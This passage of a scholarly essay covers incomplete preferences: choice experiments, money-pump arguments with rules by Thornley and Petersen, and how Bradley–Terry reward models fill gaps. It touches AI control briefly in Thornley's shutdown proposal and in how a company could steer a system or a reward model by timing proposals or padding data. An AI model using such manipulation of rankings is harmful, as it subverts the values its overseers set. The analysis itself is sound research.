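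Suppose red wins, and someone values Urn B as much as a 45% chance of winning. She should tick the middle box at most once, when Urn A has 45 red balls, because with 50 she would rather have Urn A. The five extra balls work like the improvement from A to A+. But if she thinks Urn B could contain anything from 35 to 60 red balls and can't settle on a figure, she can't rank it against an Urn A with 40, 45, 50 or 55. About half of the subjects ticked the box more than once. Hardly anyone ticked it more than once in a second experiment, which compared urns of known composition with a sure payment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), reports that about half the subjects fit a variant of Bewley's model of incomplete preferences.

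These choices conflict with complete preferences that satisfy certainty independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same sure prospect never changes their ranking. Even the worst-case rule satisfies this condition, and so gives Urn B a single value. But some people with complete preferences may like to hedge. They can prefer a coin toss between the urns to either urn, and so would tick the box several times even though their preferences have no gap.

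Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment to allow for hedging. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and let them bet on which shape was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each shape, students stated the chance of winning at which they would swap the bet for a lottery. They could give a range instead of one number, and within that range a coin toss would decide between the bet and the lottery. They could also divide their chances between the two bets.

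Suppose a student gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes. At 55%, she chooses a coin toss between a bet on the left shape and a lottery with a 55% chance of winning. If she can rank everything, the coin toss must be at least as good for her as the lottery alone. The same goes for the right shape. If she also likes to hedge, an even mixture of the two coin tosses must be at least as good as the lottery. But exactly one of the shapes is larger, so an even mixture of the two bets wins half the time, and the mixture of the two coin tosses wins 52.5% of the time. She would have to consider a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance. Someone with a gap in her preferences avoids this contradiction, because she can choose a coin toss without judging it at least as good as the lottery.

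Students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and 43% of those rounds were inconsistent with any complete preferences that allow for hedging. Most of these inconsistencies arose because a student's ranges conflicted with how she divided her chances between the bets. About 73% of students had at least one inconsistent round, though choices in 53% of all rounds fitted ordinary expected utility. Halevy and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound, since people with gaps can also choose in ways that complete preferences permit.

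One comparison in the experiment bears on choices between values. Students were about as good at spotting the larger of two rectangles as the larger of two squares with the same areas. But half of them treated the squares as an even bet, while 18% treated the rectangles that way. They gave ranges in 54% of cases for the rectangles, compared with 32% for the squares. Having to weigh length against width seems to produce something different from a tie.

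Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* finds less support for gaps. In an experiment meant to separate the explanations of why people mix options, most of the mixing fitted stochastic choice, meaning preferences that fluctuate, and gaps accounted for only a small share. Halevy and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation, carelessness, by pointing out that the violations were large and that students took longer over the rounds in which they occurred.

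Even if they are right, their experiment provides little evidence about conflicts of values. Every student wanted the 30 dollars, and one shape was larger. Urn B likewise held a definite number of red balls. The gaps in both experiments came from ignorance, so a correct completion existed. The evidence on imprecise tastes comes mainly from Nielsen and Rigotti, whose method depends more on trusting what people say.

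### Paying to put off a choice

In a 2006 working paper that Cettolin and Riedl describe, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people postpone choosing between a risky prospect and a sure amount. People postponed even when it cost them a little, which the economists took as a sign of true indecisiveness. But the wait lasted a week, so someone who already ranked the options might have paid to keep both open in case she changed her mind.

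Later experiments shortened the wait. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people faced 75 choices between lotteries. They could answer "I'm not choosing now" at a cost, but had to choose at the end of the session if the experimenters drew that choice for payment. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), people chose between headsets. One group had to choose, while the other could pay a small amount to defer, and Nielsen and Rigotti report that 35% did. The group that could defer chose more consistently, and for most of those who deferred, a model with incomplete preferences explained their choices better than ordinary utility maximisation. But the forced group's consistency may have been catching up over the session as people learned what they liked, so some of the early gaps may have been preferences that people hadn't yet formed.

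In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) distinguished ties from gaps by letting people select several options from a menu. One group could also avoid or delay the choice at a small expected cost. Someone who thinks two options are equally good can select both, while someone who can't rank them has a reason to delay. Across 50 decisions, utility maximisation best explained the choices of 33% of people, and incomplete preferences best explained those of 22%. None of the models fit the choices of the remaining roughly 45% well.

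The estimates vary even more across earlier work. In Nielsen and Rigotti's review, about 10% of people showed indecision in experiments from the 1980s, where answering "I do not know" let the experimenter choose for them. In a 2015 experiment, where people could say they were unsure but still had to give an answer, 87% said so at least once. These figures don't show how many people have gaps, but anyone who claims that nobody ever has one would have to find another explanation for several quite different kinds of behaviour.

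### Keeping what you have

Gaps could also explain the endowment effect. Bewley proposed that people with incomplete preferences show inertia, keeping their current position unless an alternative is clearly better. Suppose someone knows only that a mug is worth between $3 and $7 to her. She will pay at most $3 to buy it but, once she owns it, will demand at least $7 to sell it.

Inertia produces status quo bias in the same way. A health service that uses either rule A or rule B would keep it when offered the other, though one that uses A would switch to A+. Theorists including Michael Mandler, Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok developed explanations of this kind. In Masatlioglu and Ok's model, a person gives up what she has only for options that beat it on every criterion, and uses a single score to choose among those. If she starts with nothing, she uses the score to choose among all the options,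 so she looks like someone with complete preferences until she owns something.

The best-known rival explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Someone who values a mug at $5 and counts every loss double will pay at most $2.50 for it but won't sell it for less than $10. Another is Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva's theory of Cautious Utility (2024), in which a cautious person with the same $3 to $7 range values the mug at $3 when she would gain it and at $7 when she would lose it. Her prices are the same as under Bewley's rule, even though she can rank every trade.

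Buying and selling prices can't distinguish between these theories, so we need to look at people who own neither the mug nor the money. Loss aversion doesn't explain why they would say "don't know" or pay to delay the choice, but people do both in the experiments above. This is evidence for gaps, but not that gaps cause the endowment effect. To show that, we would need to find that people who are unsure over a wider range of prices also have a larger difference between their buying and selling prices.

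Caution is harder to tell apart from gaps, because a cautious person may ask for a coin toss as a hedge. The limits Halevy and colleagues derived can help, since complete preferences that favour hedging must stay within them. The worst-case rule does even worse in their experiment, because it never produces a range.

If choices between a mug and a pen are just noise, people who own the mug should end up with the pen about as often as people who start with neither. Under inertia, owners of either should mostly keep it. In Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber's subtler version of the noise explanation, called cognitive uncertainty, people who doubt their own calculations move their answer towards some default. As Halevy and colleagues note, this model still gives each person one number, so it can't account for the ranges their students reported.

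### Who should get the kidney

Liver policies differ from mugs and gambles in many ways. The closest experiment is about kidneys. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. A group of 62 people could choose a patient or ask for a coin toss, and a group of 60 had to choose a patient. Over 15 questions, the votes divided as follows, where the "majority patient" is the one who got more votes on a question.

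| | Majority patient | Other patient | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss allowed | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Forced to choose | 83% | 17% | – |

If the people who wanted a coin toss had chosen at random when forced to pick a patient, the majority patient would have got about 77% of the forced votes. If they had split like everyone else, the figure would have been about 89%. The actual figure lies between the two. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, people who would have asked for a coin toss chose the majority patient about 71% of the time when they had to pick. So they leaned towards that patient, but not strongly enough to choose that patient when they could ask for a coin toss instead.

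McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin toss when that was an option. This doesn't mean that they had a gap in their preferences. Some may have thought one drink shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, in which case they definitely viewed the patients' claims as equal, and the forced choice didn't reflect that view. Others may have wanted to avoid responsibility for the decision, a motive that psychologists have found to be common in moral cases.

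In a larger survey, 132 people each considered 40 pairs of patients, again with the option of a coin toss. McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of when the 106 people who used that option at least once did so. One explanation, close to the standard in the four-option example, was that people toss a coin unless one patient is better on every feature. It was not the best explanation for anyone. A model in which people toss a coin when two patients seem nearly equal was best for 29 people, and one in which they do so when both patients seem highly deserving was best for 22. A flexible neural network was best for another 30, but it doesn't explain why they chose as they did. The ranking is tentative because the models were simple and the researchers fitted them to only 20 answers per person. Still, it suggests that people will trade age against dependents more readily than a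 strict standard of "better" would allow.

People's exchange rates between criteria may not be stable, however. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues that included two programmes for controlling a polluted beach. An experimenter can ask people to choose between the programmes or to fill in a missing figure that would make the two equally good. The answers should agree, but people generally give more weight to the more prominent criterion, here pollution, when they choose. A designer who fitted weights to the choices would therefore get a different target from one who fitted them to the matching figures. People might have a true exchange rate that one method distorts, or only a rough range within which the way the question is asked determines the answer.

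The 3% rate for money gambles is probably too low for moral and political choices. People had more trouble ranking gambles that were very different, and a death averted differs from regional fairness much more than one money gamble differs from another. People have also had far less practice trading deaths for fairness than comparing sums of money. But someone with firm political convictions may find such choices easier than a bet on a verb, and in the kidney survey, 26 of the 132 people never asked for a coin toss.

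A better experiment on liver policy would use the small-improvement test on A and B, offer separate answers for "equally good", "I can't rank them" and "this should be decided by lot", and repeat the test once people knew the relevant facts.

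## Whether a sequence of choices completes the ordering anyway

Suppose an experiment like this found that people's values leave A+ and B unranked, and designers built an AI system that leaves them unranked too. The system can pick either option without going against those values. But it will usually make many choices, and choices that are harmless individually can together produce a loss. If the system can avoid such losses only by behaving as though its ordering had no gaps, then leaving the gaps open only delays completing the ordering.

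### A loss in two steps

A money pump is a series of trades in which someone pays for what they could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with the example of an academic in 1955 who prefers being a full professor to being an associate professor, and being an associate professor to being an assistant professor. But the academic also prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor, because the assistant job pays more. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the academic has the original contract again and has lost $60.

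An agent whose ordering has gaps can trade its way to a worse option even if its preferences aren't circular. If it holds A+, it might accept a trader's offer of B and then give up B for A, since neither swap is for something it ranks lower. It would end with A when it could have kept A+.

Gustafsson assumes that the agent knows all the offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more needn't be a sign of irrationality. Even so, nothing forces the system to complete both swaps. It might stop at B, and the trader would then have exchanged one option for another with no sure profit. Gustafsson therefore uses this pump only to argue that the system shouldn't make the first swap. His argument has four assumptions:

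- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. He calls this decision-tree separability.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later.

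The first two assumptions imply that one of the swaps is irrational. The third implies that the second swap isn't irrational, because A+ was no longer available and the system was choosing between two unranked options. The first swap is therefore irrational, and the fourth assumption implies that this holds even if the system would have kept B. Gustafsson admits that this may seem puzzling when the system is certain that it would keep B. He suspects that people who find it puzzling think the system would be irrational to break its own habit, a view that contradicts separability.

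### A loss in one step out of four

This precaution protects a system from the first pump, but Gustafsson constructs a second pump in which the precaution causes the loss. The system again starts with A+. The trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the system accepts one. If the system refuses all four, it keeps A+.

| Offer | What the system would get |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, worth (60, 20) |
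| 2 | A slightly worse rule, worth (59, 19) |
| 3 | B+, worth (21, 61) |
| 4 | B, worth (20, 60) |

We can work backwards from the last offer, where the system might accept or refuse B because there is a gap between A+ and B. At the third offer, refusing B+ could leave the system with B, which is worse than B+, or with A+, which is not better than B+, so the precaution requires it to accept B+. At the second offer, the system is in effect choosing between (59, 19) and B+, and it might take either. At the first offer, refusing A could leave it with (59, 19), which is worse than A, or with B+, which is not better than A. The precaution therefore requires it to accept A, although it could have kept A+ by refusing every offer.

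This version also assumes that the gaps remain when either option is made slightly worse, as they do here, and that the system expects to choose rationally later as long as it has made no irrational choices so far. The offers don't have to be likely, because Gustafsson thinks that preferences that would force a loss in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation. But he doesn't require people to have an opinion about every pair in advance. They only need a way to rank two options when they compare them, just as a calculator can work out a sum it hasn't stored.

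A short-sighted system would do better here. It would look only at the first offer and refuse A because A+ is better. The pump works on a system that looks ahead but can't count on what it will choose later.

Other arguments depend on whether this one works. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and continuity, two other axioms of expected utility, assume completeness. People who work on AI safety have also often argued that advanced agents will maximise a single score because they would otherwise suffer losses of this kind.

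### Trading only for something better

The simplest repair, once suggested by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, is to trade only for something strictly better. Bewley proposed the same inertia for people. A system that follows this rule and holds A+ refuses B, so the first pump never starts.

But suppose the system holds A, and the trader offers B and will then offer A+ in exchange for B. The system refuses B because B is not better than A, so it never gets the second offer and ends with A. It has lost nothing, but it has missed A+, which is better than A on both utility functions.

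### Remembering what it turned down

In 2023, Elliott Thornley proposed a different rule, under which a system never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. A system that holds A+ can still swap it for B. If the trader then offers A, the system refuses because A is worse than A+, which it has already turned down. It ends with B, which is not worse than A+.

In the other case, a system that has swapped A for B is free to take A+ next. But the rule doesn't require the first swap, since a system that keeps A has turned down only B. Thornley later gave a broader rule that also covers later trades. The system discards any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result that is at least as good on every utility function and better on one, then picks arbitrarily among the rest. This rules out keeping A, because swapping twice leads to A+.

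The table shows where each rule can leave the system.

| Rule | Holds A+, offers of B and then A | Holds A, offers of B and then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse any swap that isn't for something worse | A+, B or A | A, B or A+ |
| Trade only for something better | A+ | A |
| Thornley's broader rule | A+ or B | B or A+ |

Thornley's rule also blocks the pump with four offers. After refusing B+, the system won't accept B, so it will keep A+ if it refuses the third offer. It therefore has no reason to accept A at the start as a precaution.

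The rule could make the system choose something it considers worse if the system had turned down A+ and could now get only A or (59, 19), since the rule would exclude both. But a system that foresaw this choice would not have given up A+ to reach it. Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows the offers and plans ahead. The academic in 1955 has no such rule, because someone with circular preferences can avoid paying the dean only by refusing, at some point, a contract they prefer to the one they hold.

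Gustafsson considers a close relative of Thornley's rule, under which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to abandon the plan. He agrees that this rule would block his argument if rationality required agents to follow it, but he doesn't think rationality does. Suppose the system has refused three offers, planning to keep A+, and the trader now offers B. When the system made its plan, it had no preference between A+ and B. Its only reason to rule out B was presumably that B+ was better, and B+ is no longer available. Gustafsson therefore sees nothing irrational in accepting B.

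He also denies that the system should count "A after giving up A+" as worse than plain A. By the time of the second swap, A+ is gone whatever the system does, so caring about it would mean caring about a sunk cost.

A designer doesn't have to settle these points about rationality, though they may be good ones. Thornley's rule protects the system from losses without ever making it choose something worse, which is reason enough to build it in, whether or not a system without it would be irrational. The rule needs a reliable memory, which several copies of the system would have to share.

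### What Petersen proves

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal rule of this kind, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It adapts Bradley's rule, which removes every option worse than another and anything that ties with a removed option, and applies it to whole plans. At each point, the agent finds the plans acceptable from there, then drops any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. The second step only narrows down plans that the agent has no preference between, so it never overrides a preference.

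Petersen proves that an agent with this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain if it knows what choices it will face. If there is no uncertainty, it can reach exactly the outcomes that were acceptable at the start, and it never comes to regard an acceptable plan as unacceptable. The result extends to chance events whose probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For other chance events, the agent has to work backwards from the end and treat each way of settling a gap as a separate case. Bradley's original rule is not enough for an agent that works backwards, so the memory of earlier plans matters.

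This shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses, but not that the gaps last. Petersen uses "trammelling" for the worry that each choice narrows the acceptable options until the agent acts as though its preferences were complete. For agents that know what choices are coming, he replies with a conceptual argument, not a theorem. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the direction arbitrarily.

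Unforeseen choices are harder. Suppose the system picks B over A+, believing this is its last choice, and the trader then offers A. Since the system knows it could have had A+, Petersen's extended rule requires it to keep B. The rule has therefore settled a choice between A and B, which the target leaves unranked.

Petersen shows that trammelling has limits. It does not occur if unforeseen choices bring no new outcomes. If they do bring new outcomes, and chance plays no part, the choice remains open among any options that are unranked against one another and not worse than any other option. In the four-option example, these are A+, B and D.

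He also proves that the number of such options is at least the number of "comparability classes", which are groups in which every pair is ranked, with no rankings between groups. The four options form three classes, because A and A+ belong together. But this count works only if comparability is transitive, which is a strong condition. The old liver rule, worth (10, 10), violates it because it is comparable with both A and B, which are not comparable with each other. Most realistic menus will violate it too, because they will contain some option that is worse than two others that are not ranked against each other.

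### A contract between the utility functions

Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to close them. They treat such an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Their example is two friends choosing pizza toppings, but the argument also works for two officials, one who cares only about u₁ and the other only about u₂.

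Suppose the committee expects 100 decisions. In 40 of them, it will hold A and can swap it for B. In the other 60, it will hold B and can swap it for A+. The first official vetoes every swap from A to B, and the second official vetoes every swap from B to A+, so the committee ends with A 40 times and B 60 times.

Both officials can do better by signing a contract before the decisions begin. The first agrees to allow trades of A for B. The second agrees to a single random draw that, with probability two thirds, requires them to allow every trade of B for A+. On average, the committee still ends with B 60 times, but the other 40 times it now has A+ instead of A. Depending on the draw, it acts either as if it ranked A+ above B and B above A, or as if it ranked A+ and B equally and both above A. A single score can represent either ranking.

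Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third, so only agents whose preferences fit a single score have nothing left to gain. A designer or training process that adjusts the agent before anyone uses it might create the same pressure. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an informal sketch and acknowledge that it could fail if the committee members disagree about which offers are likely.

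Thornley replies that the argument depends on a short-sighted veto. A system that holds A and knows that B leads to A+ doesn't need a contract to make the first swap, because his broader rule already forbids keeping A. A system that doesn't look ahead won't notice what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. He accepts that a far-sighted designer might complete a short-sighted system's preferences, but designers can choose not to if they want the gaps, for example to make the system easier to shut down.

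Even then, completing the preferences helps only if some opportunities are more likely than others. Suppose a short-sighted system must first choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to A+, and the other half, choosing A would lead to B+. Committing the system to A or to B makes no difference, because either way it misses an improvement half the time.

Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which trades will come up. According to Thornley, they can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. Suppose the system holds A, and swapping it for B brings a 50% chance of an offer of A+. Swapping and planning to accept that offer is worth (40.5, 40.5) on average, compared with (60, 20) for keeping A. The system has a preferential gap between the two, so neither plan is a mistake.

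One critic found this unconvincing, arguing that the system should follow the plan because it is never worse than keeping A, since it gives something better half the time and something unranked relative to A the other half. But a general rule of preferring such gambles produces a cycle. It ranks B above a coin toss between (19, 59) and A+, that toss above A, A above a coin toss between (59, 19) and B+, and that second toss above B.

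Those who side with Thornley still need a way to compare gambles, because it determines which plans the agent discards. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends stochastic dominance for cases like Hare's puzzle, where it favours the improved gamble. In Thornley's example, stochastic dominance permits both keeping A and swapping it for B.

### When results add up

So far, each sequence has ended with the system holding one option. Many systems instead make separate decisions whose results add up, which leaves much less room for gaps in the ordering. Suppose the system must choose a liver rule and then a kidney rule, and people care about the total scores. The liver rules are A+ and B, and the kidney rules are worth (50, 20) and (20, 60).

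| Liver rule | Kidney rule | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | (50, 20) | (111, 41) |
| A+ | (20, 60) | (81, 81) |
| B | (50, 20) | (70, 80) |
| B | (20, 60) | (40, 120) |

The third combination is worse than the second on both scores. So if the system picks B, it must then choose the kidney rule worth (20, 60), even though there is a gap between the kidney rules considered alone. Picking B in effect limits the weight on u₁ to at most 0.4875, and the (20, 60) rule wins at every weight in that range. Further decisions can narrow the range until almost every choice follows from the earlier ones.

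We saw that when an agent can choose any lottery over a finite menu, every undominated lottery comes first under some weighting. Likewise, if the system can randomise among finitely many plans and judges them by expected totals, then for every undominated plan there is some fixed weighting under which an agent could also follow it.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore seem right about long series of decisions with cumulative results, even if their contract is unnecessary. Thornley's broader rule produces much the same behaviour when applied to the whole series. Someone could reject this conclusion by refusing to judge the series by its totals, perhaps because patients who lose out under the liver rule gain nothing from the kidney rule. But then the system's designers have to specify another standard for comparing series.

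### How it looks from outside

Critics of Thornley's rule say that an agent with preference gaps and a memory looks like an agent with complete preferences. After it turns down A+, it reliably keeps B when offered A. An observer who sees only these choices might conclude that it prefers B to A.

A long enough sequence of choices can show that an agent's preferences are incomplete. Thornley describes an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B+, an improved version of B. His rule allows this because A is not worse than anything the agent turned down. An agent with complete preferences could make the first two swaps only if it valued A and B equally, and it would then have to accept B+.

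We could also test whether the agent will give up something small to make B more likely. An agent that prefers B to A should do this, but an agent that keeps B only because it once refused A+ has no reason to. This matters for Thornley's shutdown proposal, which needs an agent that won't give up anything to make one shutdown time more likely than another.

In the discussion below Petersen's article, Wentworth says that these replies don't address his concern. He argues that the agent settles on a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the rule merely "frontloads all the trammelling". The fact that another plan was permissible matters little if the agent now defends the one it picked. Petersen answers that an agent choosing from A, A+ and B might take B today and A+ tomorrow, so today's choice doesn't reveal a preference for B. It doesn't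 reveal a tie between B and A+ either, since the agent would then have to rank B above A, which it doesn't.

Both can be right, because no single ranking describes Petersen's agent across many fresh starts, but one may describe it very well within a single long series. Patients live through only one series, so it may not matter much to them that the system could have followed another.

Thornley also concedes that an agent with gaps in its preferences has no clear reason to protect them. An agent that prefers A+ to A will usually resist a change that reverses this preference, because it would then make choices that it now considers worse. But if it has no preference between A and B, coming to prefer B would not lead to such choices. He expects an agent to close its gaps only as it meets choices that require it to, so its ranking might take a very long time to become complete, or might never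 do so. If something else pushes the agent towards a complete ranking, though, it may not resist.

### Who chose the ranking

Even when the target and the options stay the same, the order in which the options arrive can decide between A and B. Suppose the old liver rule, worth (10, 10), is in force, and the system switches only to something strictly better. The system then adopts whichever of A and B is proposed first and refuses the other.

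With Thornley's rule, the choice depends on what the system has turned down.

| Turned down earlier | Allowed in a choice between A and B |
|---|---|
| Neither A+ nor B+ | A or B |
| A+ | B |
| B+ | A |
| Both A+ and B+ | Neither |

A system can reach the last row only if it meets offers it did not foresee, and the designers of such a system would have to add an exception.

Suppose the transport company can no longer set the weight on u₁ but decides when to put proposals to the system. The company wants B, which requires the most flights. If the system trades only for something better, the company can propose B first, and the system will refuse A, A+ and D. If the system follows Thornley's rule, the company can wait until the system holds B and then propose A+ with a short deadline. If the system lets that offer lapse, it can't accept A afterwards, although it could still accept A+ if it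 were offered again.

A single refusal usually doesn't complete the ordering, because it settles only some comparisons. A long series of choices with cumulative results can settle nearly all of them, and the system then ranks options in practice much as it would with a fixed weight. People who think any order-preserving completion is acceptable have no objection to this, as long as no better plan was available. For those who think every completion adds a value judgement, it is worse than an openly chosen weight, because an early coin toss, a default or the timing of a proposal set the exchange rate, possibly without anyone noticing.

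Better planning removes some of the dependence on order. A system that knows all the proposals in advance can compare complete plans, as Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu do when computing strategies for games. The arbitrary step is then choosing among the undominated plans, and policymakers could make that choice themselves before the system starts. When proposals arrive unexpectedly, the system can keep a record of what it turned down and report when that record, rather than the target, rules out an option. Policymakers could then tell it to disregard a refusal they never approved, for example when an offer of A+ lapsed before they heard about it.

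## How reward models learned from comparisons fill the gaps

In the examples so far, somebody had written down u₁ and u₂. People who train language models usually have no such functions. They fit a reward model to annotators' choices between pairs of outputs, and the model ranks A+ against B whether or not anybody had a view about which is better. Because nobody sets a weight on u₁, it is harder to tell where the added comparisons came from.

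### Fitting scores to choices

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two outputs x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), then

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when x leads by one point and 95% when x leads by three. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement.

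The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility, since its zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. The formula also cannot represent a gap in the ordering, because a 50% chance means equal scores, which is a tie.

### A compromise between three comparisons

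Suppose annotators compare each pair from A+, A and B equally often. They choose A+ over A 99% of the time. They can't rank B against either of the others, so they pick at random and both comparisons split 50:50. No three scores reproduce these results, because the 50:50 splits require B to have the same score as both A+ and A, and then A+ and A would tie.

At the best fit, each option's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. A+ wins 0.99 of its comparisons with A and 0.5 of those with B, for a total of 1.49. B's total is 1 and A's is 0.51, so by symmetry B's score is halfway between the other two. If B is s points from each, the logistic function of s plus the logistic function of 2s must equal 1.49, which gives s ≈ 0.74.

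| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 99% | 81% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 68% |
| B over A | 50% | 68% |

The fit adds two preferences that no annotator expressed, for A+ over B and for B over A, and weakens the one preference that all annotators share. More answers of the same kind would not help, since the percentages are already exact.

Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that if every output can have any score and the data cover all pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by their Borda score, the chance of beating a randomly drawn candidate. If annotators reliably choose the better of two options and toss a coin when neither is better, a better option does at least as well against every rival as a worse one does, so the ranking is an order-preserving completion.

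But the Borda score also depends on which candidates are in the data. A+ ranks above B only because the data include A, which A+ nearly always beats. Suppose we add two poorer versions of B, worth (19, 59) and (18, 58), and annotators again toss a coin whenever they can't rank a pair. The fit now predicts that B beats A+ about 62% of the time. With only one of them added, A+ and B tie. The transport company could therefore raise B's rank by submitting a few poorer versions of it, without changing anyone's mind about A+ and B.

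Halpern and colleagues discuss a related weakness, that near-duplicate outputs can change the learned scores. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so near-duplicates are common. Giving less weight to outputs that closely resemble many others makes the scores stable, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

Developers often simplify the data further by keeping only the majority's answer for each pair. If three annotators can't rank a pair and each tosses a coin, one option still gets a majority. The gap then enters the data as a win for that option and counts as much as a unanimous vote for A+ over A.

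### Pairs that nobody compared

Real datasets cover a tiny share of the possible pairs. In the three-option example, leaving out just one comparison changes where the fit places B. If the comparison of A+ with B is missing, the fit puts B level with A and predicts that A+ beats B 99% of the time. If the comparison of A with B is missing instead, the fit puts B level with A+ and predicts that B beats A 99% of the time.

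Now suppose annotators compare A+ with A, and B with its poorer version worth (19, 59), but never compare options across the two pairs. Their answers fix only the difference within each pair, so A+ could be far above B or far below it, depending on some other part of the training procedure.

Regularisation, a penalty that discourages large scores, can fill the gap. It centres both pairs on zero, which ties A+ with B and puts B above A. Without the penalty, the random seed can determine the order. If each option has its own score, every training step on a comparison raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount. The average of each pair therefore stays at its random starting value, and a different seed can reverse the order of A+ and B.

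In practice, a reward model calculates scores from features of the text instead of storing one for each output, so what it learns about one pair affects all the others. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂, and both weights start at zero. In each comparison, annotators prefer the output that is one point higher on both functions, so training raises the two weights equally and A+ beats B by 82 to 80. If the engineers had entered u₂ in units a tenth the size, making its numbers ten times larger, the same data would have put B far ahead.

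If a few people do compare A+ with B, the result depends on who they are. If most of them come from regions where patients wait longest, B will probably win. Smart and colleagues note that researchers are also replacing annotators with language models, so the comparisons may reflect the tendencies of a single model.

All these reward models fit the annotators' answers equally well and disagree only on pairs unlike those in the data, so testing them on more comparisons of the same kind would not tell them apart. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measured such disagreement by building ten reward models and calculating how much their scores for the same output varied. The ten shared a partly trained base, so their scores probably vary less than those of reward models that different companies build from scratch. This variation can't be used to count gaps in the ordering,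 because scores also vary where people have a clear preference that nobody recorded.

### Choices people had to make

Annotators usually have to choose one output even when they can't rank the pair. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, such an annotator uses a slightly different weight each time, and the learner wrongly treats the variation as error.

Suppose an annotator's weight on u₁ averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At the average weight, A+ totals 41 points and A and B total 40 each. She always chooses A+ over A, because no weight puts A ahead. But she chooses A+ over B only about 60% of the time, because a small drop in the weight reverses that comparison. The Bradley–Terry formula has to give both choices the same probability, because A+ leads by one point in each.

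Benavoli and colleagues prove that she seems to make more mistakes the more the two functions differ, even though she has made none and her preferences are consistent wherever she has any. The proof assumes that her weighting of the two functions varies only slightly and at random, but they note that other ways of settling forced choices have a similar effect.

People seem to find these choices hard. Flanigan and Si coded 20 interviews in which people compared kidney patients, and in 18 they found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or calling the choice difficult. They then simulated the losses from forcing an answer. Their simulated person ranks candidates for some benefit by five features with fixed weights, and the learner estimates those weights with a Bradley–Terry model. When undecided, the simulated person answers in one of three ways. The losses below are shares of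 the difference in value between the best and worst available choices.

| Answer when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important feature that separates the candidates | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers therefore do little harm in most decisions but a lot in a few. The coin toss does the least harm on average because it adds noise without favouring any feature. However, the simulated person has correct weights despite being indecisive, so the losses measure how badly the learner misses those weights. If the target contains no exact weights, the learner has none to recover, and a low average loss doesn't justify the weights it learns.

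An even split between A+ and B could come from annotators who all choose at random, or from two equally large groups with firm and opposite views. Telling these apart takes a second comparison per person. If we ask each person about A+ and B, and then about A and B, people with firm views choose B both times or neither time, while people who choose at random do so only half the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of voter in a population.

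Some values may be missing from the comparisons. Annotators usually judge one case at a time, such as which of two patients should get a particular liver, but regional evenness is a property of all the allocations together. Flanigan and Si prove that certain values of this kind do not affect answers about single cases. Suppose two livers are available, and someone cares almost entirely about two patients getting one each, and very slightly about favouring the patient who is her relative. When she is asked about one liver alone, equality gives her no reason to choose either patient, because it depends on who gets the other liver, so her answers reflect only her slight favouritism. The learner concludes that her relative should get both livers, which is nearly the worst outcome by her standards.

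If u₂ disappeared from the data like this, the reward model would contain no conflict between deaths and evenness, so an engineer looking for gaps wouldn't find any.

### Buttons for "tie"

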